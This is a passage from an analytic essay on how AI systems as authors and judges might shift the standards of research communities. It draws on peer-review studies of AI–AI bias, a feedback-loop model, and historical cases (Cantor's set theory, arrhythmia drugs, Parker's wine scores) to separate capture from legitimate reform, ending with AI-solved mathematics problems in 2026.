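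The experiment would need roughly 400 judges in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.44 points. This assumes the same variation as in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the change in a researcher's mark for the repeated idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If each judge rated ten repeated papers instead of one, and the errors were independent, about 40 judges per group would be enough. Detecting a change in the gap between two styles would take more judges, because the marks for both styles are noisy.

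Experts who haven't already read a great deal of AI work would be even harder to find. Researchers could instead recruit students about to enter a new field and randomly vary the papers they learn from. The students would have little taste in that field to unlearn, so the experiment would probably overstate how easily AI changes established judges. But it would show how the next generation might form its taste.

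## AI systems as judges of AI work

A community's standard can also change without any member's taste changing, if the community hands part of its judging to an AI system with different preferences. Suppose a journal's referees prefer short proofs but let an AI system do half of their reviewing, and the system prefers long ones. The journal will publish more long proofs even though the referees still prefer short ones. The system doesn't have to persuade anyone or weaken anyone's skill to have this effect.

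### From AI judge to training data

The effect can build up, because a judge's choices influence what later authors and later AI systems learn from:

1. AI systems write papers or help people write them.
2. An AI judge helps choose which papers to publish and slightly favours those in an AI's style.
3. Students and authors take the published papers as examples.
4. Developers train the next models on the published papers, and those models write and judge accordingly.

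Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the papers submitted to a journal are in an AI's style and that people think the two styles equally good. An AI judge chooses every paper the journal publishes and favours the AI's style, so the odds that a paper is in that style are 1.5 times as high among published papers as among submissions. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so 60 per cent of the published papers are in that style. If each year's submissions have the same mix as the previous year's published papers, the share rises to 69 per cent in the second year and 88 per cent in the fifth.

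If people choose half of the papers and ignore style, the share still reaches 73 per cent in the fifth year. Neutral human judges therefore slow the loop but do not stop it. It would stop only if some judges preferred the other style or authors stopped imitating what the journal publishes.

The loop can also operate without a journal. When developers use an AI judge to score a model's answers during training, the judge's preferences directly shape the next model. Authors can also adapt their papers to an AI's preferences before submission. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) offered authors at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, private AI feedback on their drafts. When another conference, ICML, tried the tool, 31 per cent of responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to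 run new experiments. Much of this feedback concerns errors and clarity, so it may improve papers by the existing standard rather than change it.

### Do AI judges favour AI work?

Early research tested whether models favour their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked three models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognise them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reviews later studies and reports that they found a smaller and less regular effect. In one 2026 study of 20 AI judges, eight favoured their own answers over others of equal quality and nine marked their own down. Another study found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, so some apparent self-preference may be a preference for predictable text.

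A general preference for AI writing matters more for a canon. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for one with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Grietzer, who proposed the mathematician AI, was among the researchers. For each item, they paired a description by a person with one by an AI model. Five models then chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend. When GPT-4 had written the AI description, the results were as follows:

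| Description | AI judges chose GPT-4's | People chose GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference may reflect real quality. The evidence of bias is the difference between the models' and people's preference rates. This difference was smaller for abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, which the models chose 60 per cent of the time and people 49 per cent, and it disappeared for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are also rough, because they come from only 13 research assistants recruited through a job board.

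Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models may not have been responding to AI authorship itself, since they weren't told who had written what. This matters for whether AI discriminates against people, but a judge that favors a style AI systems share would have much the same effect on a canon as one that favors AI authorship.

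Žatuchin reanalysed the data to see whether each model gave its own text an extra advantage. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the test would very probably have detected a 5-point advantage. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest, but the data are public. If the models share a taste, a journal can't remove the bias by having one company's model judge papers written by another's. But the result applies only to five models from 2024 or earlier, and some other studies have found that judges favour models from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

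These tests varied an item's presentation but not the item itself. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on the research ideas themselves. At Pennsylvania State University, 35 student teams, about half of them working with AI, each wrote a one-page research proposal and revised it a week later, producing 70 proposals in total. Human reviewers and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on six scales, including novelty, feasibility and overall quality.

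The human reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals and the other proposals the same average score, 3.61. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers differed most on how broadly an idea could apply: GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others, while the reviewers rated them 0.16 points lower.

A serious weakness of the study is that its proposals covered 20 research questions, but only one question was addressed by both teams with AI and teams without it. GPT-4.1 may therefore have preferred the questions that the AI-assisted teams happened to work on. Some questions lead to more widely applicable ideas than others, which could explain the largest difference. The main tests also count the two versions of each team's proposal separately, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even so, when Chen and colleagues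 tested directly whether GPT-4.1 favoured AI-assisted proposals more than people did, the result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They reported this comparison only for GPT-4.1, so the study is suggestive at most.

### How much judging AI already does

Researchers in machine learning publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI helped with at least 15.8 per cent of the reviews for the ICLR conference in 2024. The share has since risen steeply. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and both classified more than half of the reviews as generated or refined by AI. One detector, from the company Pangram, classified 24 per cent as fully AI-generated and 32 per cent as human reviews that AI had refined. The other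 classified 5 per cent as fully AI-generated and 61 per cent as refined by AI.

Pangram reports that its detector never confused fully human reviews with fully AI-generated ones in a test on reviews from 2022. The disagreement is mostly about reviews that mix human and AI writing, so this result doesn't settle it.

Bans reduce reviewers' use of AI but don't end it. ICML 2026, which received 24,661 papers, gave each reviewer one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the papers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) use Pangram's detector to estimate that reviewers wrote without AI 52 per cent of the reviews for papers under the ban and 37 per cent of those for other papers. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5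 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted using it in ways the policy prohibited.

The organisers assigned some papers to the ban at random, so Kim and colleagues could measure the policy's effect. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers randomly assigned to the ban and 26.5 per cent of the comparison group, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. This is good evidence that allowing limited AI help doesn't make reviewers more generous. An earlier study of ICLR 2024 found higher scores in AI-assisted reviews, but lenient reviewers may have been more likely to use AI.

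The experiment provides less evidence about whether AI changes the standard. If AI help raised the scores of papers in an AI's style and lowered the scores of others by the same amount, the averages would stay the same. Many reviewers in both groups also used AI, so the comparison would understate the effect of having AI do all the judging.

Some conferences now use AI reviewers officially. AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Only 13.8 per cent of the responding reviewers and committee members said an AI review had changed their view of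 a paper.

In the same survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities. The AI's advantage was largest in finding technical errors, where the standard is relatively fixed. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, and some wrote that the system had trouble judging which issues mattered most. It was therefore weaker at judging significance, where the standard is more open to interpretation.

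AI also writes many of the papers under review, which completes the first two steps of the loop. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, ran Pangram's detector on the 969 papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The detector flagged every passage as AI-generated in 28.2 per cent of them. The figure for papers accepted at ICLR 2026 was 1 per cent, so the amount of AI writing varies greatly with the kind of paper.

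### How well AI taste matches expert taste

If AI judges ranked work as experts do, delegating judgement to them would have little effect on a standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they do, using proposals for AI safety research written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

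Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model tested, picked the experts' favourite proposal 60 per cent of the time. A judge that guessed would do so half the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would do so 77 per cent of the time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. When both addressed the same question, there was some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly each proposal answered it.

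A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers behind the human figure in *TASTE* had talked over their judgments and the models hadn't. One of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. An AI judge would therefore often be deciding cases on which experts had no common view, and it could settle them by its own preferences without overruling anyone.

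Average scores can hide a difference in taste. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1's marks were closer to the human panel's average than a typical reviewer's were, with an average error of 0.48 points against 0.57. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the panel about the best proposal on a question only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for individual reviewers. A conference that checked only whether an AI judge gave sensible marks could miss this difference in taste.

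*IdeaTaste* (2026) examines taste through what models would choose to work on. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the real papers on chance of success and closest to them on presentation. A judge that gave too much weight to presentation would therefore overrate AI proposals relative to human ones.

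*IdeaTaste* will repeat the comparison with each year's new papers. If the scores rise, the models may have learned human taste, or researchers may have started choosing the approaches that AI systems suggest, and the scores alone can't show which.

### Whether AI judges would be fairer

Human judges are an imperfect standard of comparison. Referees often disagree with one another, favour well-known authors and resist unorthodox findings. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had considered those human reviews unusually good. They also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. At BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal,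 two editors who didn't know who had written each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven qualities.

These studies compare the reviews, which help authors improve their papers and help editors understand the papers. A system can write excellent comments and still rank papers differently than the community does, and the ranking matters more for the canon.

AI judges may also be less consistent than people expect. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which AI models repeatedly reviewed the same conference papers. The most consistent model gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5 per cent of papers. This is a demanding test, though, because a model that gave each paper its usual score 94 per cent of the time, independently in each run, would do about as well.

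Consistency can even be a disadvantage. Suppose each human referee's mark is typically off by 1 point, for reasons unrelated to style, so the average of three referees is off by about 0.6 points. An AI judge with a random error of only 0.2 points would be more accurate on most papers, even if it also added 0.13 points to every paper in an AI's style. But averaged over 100 papers in that style, the human error shrinks to about 0.06 points while the AI's bias of 0.13 remains, so the AI judge would still give that style an advantage across the field.

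AI judges have an advantage when human referees share a bias, such as a preference for famous universities. Averaging the referees' judgements doesn't remove a shared bias, but an AI judge that can't see the authors' names might remove much of it. It is less clear that AI judges would improve on cliques. A clique can keep good work out of its own journal, but a rival clique may publish that work elsewhere. If every journal used AI judges with the same taste, authors whose work didn't suit that taste would have nowhere else to publish.

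The argument for AI judges is strongest for anchored criteria, such as whether a proof contains an error, because people can check the verdict. For open criteria, the argument holds if the bias that AI systems share is smaller than the human biases it replaces. A community could test this by having people and AI systems judge the same papers independently, then comparing their verdicts separately for AI-assisted and other work. The test requires enough experienced human judges who still do their own reviewing.

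## Capture of a community and legitimate reform of its standards

A community needs its own judgement to assess an AI's. If it loses that judgement, one producer's tastes may become the standard, with nobody able to object. But many good changes to standards also start with one producer. Rembrandt changed what people wanted from a portrait, and few would call that a loss. Anyone who worries about an AI's influence over a standard therefore needs a way to tell capture from legitimate reform.

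A producer has captured a community if the community's independent judgement has weakened and, as a result, its standards follow the producer's interests or habits. Suppose mathematicians come to admire an AI's long proofs, but many could still explain what is wrong with a long proof and would lose nothing by saying so. The AI has then influenced the community's standard without capturing the community. Capture doesn't require a plan, because the standards can simply follow the producer's habits. The definition also doesn't assume a true standard of depth that the community has missed, so it avoids the objection that nothing has been gamed when judges set their own standard.

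### Bribery, persuasion and value capture

A bribe buys a referee's verdict but usually doesn't change the referee's taste, so it stops working when the payments stop. Referees in a captured community believe the verdicts they give, so looking for dishonest referees won't reveal the capture.

Persuasion and capture both produce sincere verdicts, but persuasion leaves judges able to check the argument and reject it. This difference is a matter of degree. For example, a young mathematician whose grant, software and supervisor all come from one company may hear good arguments for that company's style of proof but have little to compare them with.

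The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses a similar term, "value capture", for something else. In *Value Capture*, he describes a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They adopt an explicit and usually simplified version of a value, often a number, from their surroundings without modifying it, and it comes to dominate their decisions. In one of his examples, two friends on holiday skip the opera and cancel dinners because they haven't met the step goals on their fitness trackers.

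Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by U.S. News & World Report. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate law or on serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Nguyen reports, from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, that most applicants began to care directly about rank once the rankings appeared. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions because keeping them meant falling in the rankings and losing donations and applicants. He counts only the applicants as a clear case of value capture, since the administrators may have kept their old values and yielded to pressure.

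Value capture and capture of a community can occur separately. A community could pick up an AI's taste from thousands of examples, without any score or written rule, and its members could each adapt that taste to their own work. This wouldn't be value capture, but the AI's producer might still have captured the community. Value capture can also occur without capture of a community, as when a person becomes obsessed with step counts without making any producer's work look better.

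The two overlap in what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people keep describing their values in the same words but use a metric to decide what those words apply to. Mathematicians might still say they value depth, for example, but rely on an AI's ratings to decide which papers are deep. This would be both kinds of capture if the ratings favoured the AI's own papers and few mathematicians could rate papers without the AI.

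Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, because ready-made values save effort. Their drawback is that they fit poorly. For example, improvising comedians have learned to accept every suggestion and build on it, which works on stage but would ruin analytic philosophy. The same problem arises when a standard develops around one producer's abilities, since the community may have needed something else.

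### How independent judgement weakens

Money can change who has influence without changing anyone's views. A funder may support researchers who already work the way it prefers, so they publish more and train more students. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) also lists sponsors' influence over the research agenda as a source of bias. This influence occurs before there are any results to judge.

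People can end up applying a standard by using a tool built on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Wine Reviews Are Ripe for Debate* (2003) describes Enologix, a laboratory that analysed the chemistry of wines that critics liked and helped other wineries adjust theirs. Its president said that clients' scores rose by five points on average. A winemaker who follows such advice applies the critics' taste whether or not he shares it. Employers can also reward winemakers for meeting the critics' standard, as Fetzer Vineyards did by paying bonuses that depended partly on winemakers' scores in leading wine publications.

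These routes are more dangerous when a community depends on a single supplier. If one company's AI searched the literature, checked the proofs and suggested the problems, mathematicians who disliked its taste would have to give up all three services to escape it. If they kept using it, they would also have to accept any change in taste that came with the next version.

The people who hold the older standard may also leave. Suppose a field has a hundred referees, five of the older ones retire each year, and one producer trains all the replacements. After ten years, the producer's students make up half the referees.

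All these routes pass through a practice's institutions, because they hand out its external goods.

### Four tests

Four questions can help to distinguish reform from capture:

1. Would the earlier judges accept the change for reasons they could state, knowing how it came about?
2. Would judges who had not been exposed to the producer reach it too?
3. Could the community still reverse it?
4. Does it chiefly favour what the producer does well?

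The question about earlier judges covers how the change came about because people may accept a new standard more readily if they don't know who paid its advocates. But the question can count against a real advance in taste, since MacIntyre's listener can't yet say why Bartók's last quartets are good.

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn raised a more general difficulty in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that rival schools may disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so each school's case convinces only people who already share its standards. His examples include a dispute around 1800 between the French chemists Claude-Louis Berthollet and Joseph Proust. Proust held that chemical compounds always contain their elements in fixed proportions. When Berthollet pointed to substances whose proportions varied, Proust classed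 them as mixtures. If schools disagree this deeply, the old school will reject the new standard whether it is a reform or the product of capture.

Kuhn partly answered this in a later essay, where he listed five qualities that scientists of every school want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists weigh them differently, so the list doesn't settle disputes, but each side can use it to give reasons that the other recognises. Tao's list of the qualities of good mathematics could do the same for mathematicians. The test can then be whether the earlier judges would take the reasons for the change seriously, even if they wouldn't all agree with them. Rival schools can also agree about how a change happened. For example, two mathematicians with opposite ideas of depth can both see that one company paid for every new post. Even so, the test will sometimes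 have no answer, because the earlier judges will recognise good reasons on both sides.

Asking unexposed judges avoids relying on people from the past, but it can be unfair to original work. If people could learn what a portrait might be only from Rembrandt's pictures, judges who had never seen them would not arrive at his standard. The remedy is to choose judges who don't depend on the producer for money, tools or training, and to show them the work and the arguments for it. If they come to share the new standard, that is good evidence for it. Their failure to share it is weaker evidence against it, because they may not have studied the work for long enough or may be loyal to their own tradition.

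A good reform may be very hard to undo, as with accountants' move away from Roman numerals, so reversibility is not a reliable test of legitimacy, even though it looks easier to check. The test should be whether people could still argue for the older standard and act on it if they won the argument. For this, a community needs people who understand the older standard, posts in which they can work and some tools that don't assume the new one, though it may never use them.

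The question about the producer's strengths also needs care, because people who introduce a standard are usually good at meeting it, as Rembrandt was at painting in his own style. The more important question is whether others can also excel under the new standard, including at work that the producer does badly. In the earlier illustration with five papers, the judges' new preference for power over depth gives the AI an advantage over human authors only if they can't write powerful papers as well as it can. If they soon wrote better ones, the change would look much less like capture.

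### Cantor's infinite sets

In the nineteenth century, many mathematicians treated infinity only as a way of talking about processes that never end. Carl Friedrich Gauss protested in 1831 against treating an infinite quantity as something complete. Georg Cantor came to disagree while working on the accepted problem of whether a function can be written as a sum of waves in more than one way. To solve it, he had to describe infinite sets of exceptional points, and he later studied infinite sets for their own sake.

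Cantor counted two sets as the same size if he could pair off their members with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number n pairs with 2n. In 1874 he proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers. His simpler proof of 1891 starts from a supposed list of every decimal between 0 and 1. Using only 4s and 5s, one can write a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first number's first digit, whose second digit differs from the second number's second digit, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list was incomplete.

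Leopold Kronecker, a powerful professor in Berlin, thought that mathematicians should construct everything from whole numbers in a finite number of steps, and he rejected much of Cantor's work. Cantor never obtained the Berlin post he wanted and spent his career in Halle. Even Gösta Mittag-Leffler, an editor who supported Cantor, persuaded him in 1885 to withdraw a paper that Mittag-Leffler thought had come a hundred years too soon.

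Mathematicians accepted set theory largely because they found uses for it. Speakers at the first International Congress of Mathematicians, in 1897, described its value in the study of functions. In 1900 David Hilbert put one of Georg Cantor's questions first on his list of open problems, and two years later Henri Lebesgue published a theory of integration that relied on sets. Meanwhile, Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in the unrestricted idea of a set. Ernst Zermelo responded in 1908 with axioms that limited which sets exist.

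The earlier judges would have disagreed. Analysts of the 1870s would have recognised a better theory of integration as a reason to accept infinite sets. Kronecker would probably have wanted to know how to construct them, and mathematicians who share his concern still work without much of Cantor's theory. This is close to the situation Kuhn described, although the two sides shared problems and methods of proof.

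Set theory does better on the other questions about its origin. Richard Dedekind was already using infinite sets in his work on numbers before he and Cantor met in 1872, so at least one able judge had independently begun working in the same direction. The new standard also did little to favour Cantor. Other people produced many of the best results in set theory, and he never answered the question that Hilbert put first. He had few posts to give out, and the mathematician with the most power over careers opposed him.

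The adoption of set theory would be very difficult to reverse, because textbooks in almost every branch of mathematics now use the language of sets. But people who reject parts of the theory can still publish, teach and explain their reasons.

### Heart drugs and industrial selection

A community can also change its standards for much worse reasons while everyone in it behaves honestly. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) examines drugs that doctors prescribed for irregular heartbeats. Such irregularities come before most heart attacks, so doctors hoped suppressing them would prevent the attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some irregularities worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

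Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats. This took days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. The companies also chose Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. The talks on efficacy favoured his approach, and researchers with other views attended but didn't present. When Winkle found possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

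The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Researchers without industry money began to use the quicker measure too. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large randomised trial, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

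Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth held the same views before and after he received the money. The companies could find researchers whose honest methods suited them and help those researchers do more work, so they didn't need to corrupt anyone.

They tested this explanation in a computer model of 20 researchers who choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and giving it succeeds 45 per cent of the time. In each round, the researchers try whichever option they think is better and update their beliefs from their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer takes on the method of an existing researcher. The chance that the newcomer takes on a particular researcher's method is proportional to the number of trials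 that researcher runs.

Industry pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Suppose five of the 20 researchers use such methods, and each researcher runs 75 trials a round without industry money. A newcomer's chance of learning one of those five methods equals their share of all trials, which is 25 per cent. If industry pays each of the five for another 100 trials, the chance rises to 5 × 175 ÷ (5 × 175 + 15 × 75), or about 44 per cent. The money doesn't change anyone's method or reasoning, but in the simulations it made the community less likely to settle on the right answer.

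Independent funding can make the problem worse. In the model, researchers' own capacity is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials a round, and a public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75. Half of the researchers without industry money qualify. Among those who get 20 extra trials from industry, 90 per cent qualify, because a capacity above 55 is then enough. Rewarding productivity therefore gives a second advantage to researchers whom industry has already made productive. The agency did much better in the simulations when it ignored the trials that industry had paid for.

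The model also gives a reason to doubt that variety protects a community. Industry could influence the result only if researchers used different methods, because otherwise it had nothing to select from. Even without industry money, greater differences in method made the community less likely to find the right answer. But the model has a correct answer, and a method that hides it is worse. In mathematics, a variety of tastes may be valuable in itself, though a funder could still choose which ones to support.

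The change in heart research fails most of the tests. Lown's group had already rejected the quicker measure as a sufficient guide to treatment, and researchers with no firm view would have had good reason for caution if they had known how companies chose whom to fund. Morganroth would have accepted the change, since he had favoured the measure from the start. The communities simulated without industry money, which are a rough substitute for unexposed judges, did better. The new measure also favoured the companies' drugs, which were good at suppressing irregular beats.

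But the community was still able to reverse the change. Many researchers whom industry had funded took leading roles in the trial that discredited the drugs. They could do this because they still agreed that a heart drug should keep people alive, and they could count deaths in a trial.

### Robert Parker's scores

Wine has no such trial. In 1978 Robert Parker, a lawyer in Baltimore, started a newsletter called The Wine Advocate, in which he scored wines out of 100. Every wine got 50 points automatically and could earn up to 5 more for colour, 15 for aroma, 20 for flavour and finish, and 10 for overall quality or potential to improve (Shapin, 2005, *Hedonistic Fruit Bombs*). Parker thought that critics were too close to the trade and had praised thin, badly made wine from famous estates. He paid his own way and refused free bottles.

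Many drinkers came to buy wine by its score alone, which is a case of value capture. Schoenfeld (2015), in *The Wrath of Grapes*, quotes the winemaker Michael Mondavi recalling that customers came into shops with a wine's name and rating, but nothing about its style. Steve Matthiasson, another winemaker, and his wife loved a 1998 Napa Valley wine that critics had dismissed, but they didn't dare take it to dinner at friends' houses and brought wines they liked less.

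Parker often gave his highest scores to intense wines from very ripe grapes, and producers adjusted their wines to suit his taste. Château Kirwan in Bordeaux hired Michel Rolland, a consultant and friend of Parker's, and made its wines more concentrated and oaky. Shapin reports that its scores rose from 78 for the 1990 vintage to at least 91 for the 2000. French winemakers had become so dependent on the ratings that they despaired when Parker missed his annual visit after the invasion of Iraq.

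Parker's effect on wine as a whole is harder to judge. Alston, Fuller and colleagues (2011), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found that the average sugar content of California's wine grapes rose by almost 7 per cent between 1990 and 2008. Riper grapes contain more sugar and make stronger wine. Warming explained little of the rise, since growing-season temperatures showed no clear trend over the period. The pattern fits the idea that wineries were seeking riper flavours to please critics, but Alston and colleagues didn't measure critics' influence, and changes in which grapes farmers grew, and where, also mattered. *The Big Parkerization Lie*, published in Robert Parker Wine Journal, rejects the whole idea, but Parker's own publication is not a neutral source.

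The earlier judges would probably have accepted part of the change. A drinker in 1970 could agree that wine shouldn't be dirty or diluted, and in France the most admired vintages already tended to come from warm years, when the grapes ripened fully. Very ripe wines were more contentious. Parker gave the 2003 Château Pavie between 95 and 100 points, while the British critic Jancis Robinson gave it 12 out of 20 and Michael Broadbent, of the auction house Christie's, called it undrinkable. They disagreed with Parker about what a Bordeaux should be, but didn't dispute his ability to taste.

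There is also some evidence of what people would have preferred without Parker. According to The Peak's *Debunking Robert Parker's biggest critics on Parkerisation*, the winemaking expert Émile Peynaud had been steering Bordeaux towards cleaner, fruitier and more supple wines since at least the 1960s. Sceptics at the time complained of "Peynaudization". But Peynaud also wanted wines that would age well, so his example suggests that people would have preferred fruitier wines without Parker, but not necessarily the ripest wines that Parker praised.

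The change was partly reversible. Goldstein (2010), who had co-written a competing wine guide, observed that the exaggerated style had already gone out of fashion among enthusiasts. The next year, a group of California producers began promoting lighter wines under the name In Pursuit of Balance. Schoenfeld credits much of their success to a new generation of sommeliers, the people who choose wines for restaurants. A generation earlier, New York had about five working sommeliers, and by 2015 a single restaurant had six. These sommeliers had their own training and didn't depend on Parker's approval. Small growers in Europe had also kept making wines in older styles, so drinkers could still discover that they preferred them.

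The question about the producer's strengths doesn't fit this case well, because Parker judged wine rather than making it. The new standard favoured warm regions such as Napa Valley, where grapes ripen fully almost every year, and consultants such as Rolland. It may also have favoured Parker's way of working, since an intense wine probably stands out more than a subtle one when a critic tastes dozens in a row. An AI that only reviewed papers could gain influence in the same way, by rewarding whatever was easiest for it to recognise.

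### Where the tests disagree

| | Set theory | Heart drugs | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would earlier judges accept the change? | Divided | Mostly not | Cleaner wine, yes; very ripe wine, divided |
| Would unexposed judges reach it? | Probably | Probably not | Partly |
| Could the community reverse it? | With great difficulty | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
| Does it chiefly favour the producer? | No | Yes | Unclear |

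Set theory looks like a legitimate reform, and the heart drugs come closest to capture. Wine lies somewhere between them, because many drinkers and winemakers gave up their own judgement, but enough independent critics, growers and sommeliers remained to resist.

Ranking the cases by reversibility gives nearly the opposite order. Mathematicians would find set theory the hardest change to undo because it has been so useful, whereas cardiologists abandoned the most harmful change soon after one trial. Reversibility is therefore a poor test of whether a change is good. It is a better guide to how much harm a mistake would do and whether a community has lost the means to correct one. Cardiologists had those means, but used them only after many patients had died.

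The earlier judges disagree with one another in all three cases, so their opinion alone rarely settles the matter. Asking them about each part of a change separately is more helpful. A single verdict on Parker would not have distinguished between removing faults from wine and making it as ripe as possible. An AI might likewise teach mathematicians to write fuller proofs and to lose interest in short ones. Most would welcome the first change, but many would not welcome the second.

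A gain for the producer is easier to measure than the opinions of past or unexposed judges, but it is also the easiest sign of capture to misread, because a brilliant newcomer may gain from a change that everyone has good reason to accept. The case for capture is much stronger when the change favours the producer and independent judges still reject it after studying the work and the arguments. In heart research, a count of deaths eventually proved the independent judges right, but no count could do this for an open criterion such as depth.

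## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

In February 2026, Grietzer proposed that an AI might influence the future only through excellent work, and he used mathematics as his main example. By the end of November, AI systems had solved several of the field's most famous problems, and mathematicians were arguing in public about what now deserves a job or a prize. The year shows how a practice's standards respond when machines supply much of its strongest work, but it can't show how an AI of Grietzer's kind would behave, because nobody had trained these systems to follow his rule.

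### From May to November

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's guess about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

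On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had set its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 230, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

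On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

Mathematics therefore has at least two dominant, rival AI producers. This makes the field less dependent on any one company than it would be with a single supplier, though models from different companies may still have similar tastes, as AI judges seem to.

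### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians needed about a day to establish that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, report confirming that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. One of these checkers took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

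Even this criterion depends on people at one point, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, since experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. It was harder for the October results, 42 per cent of which came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

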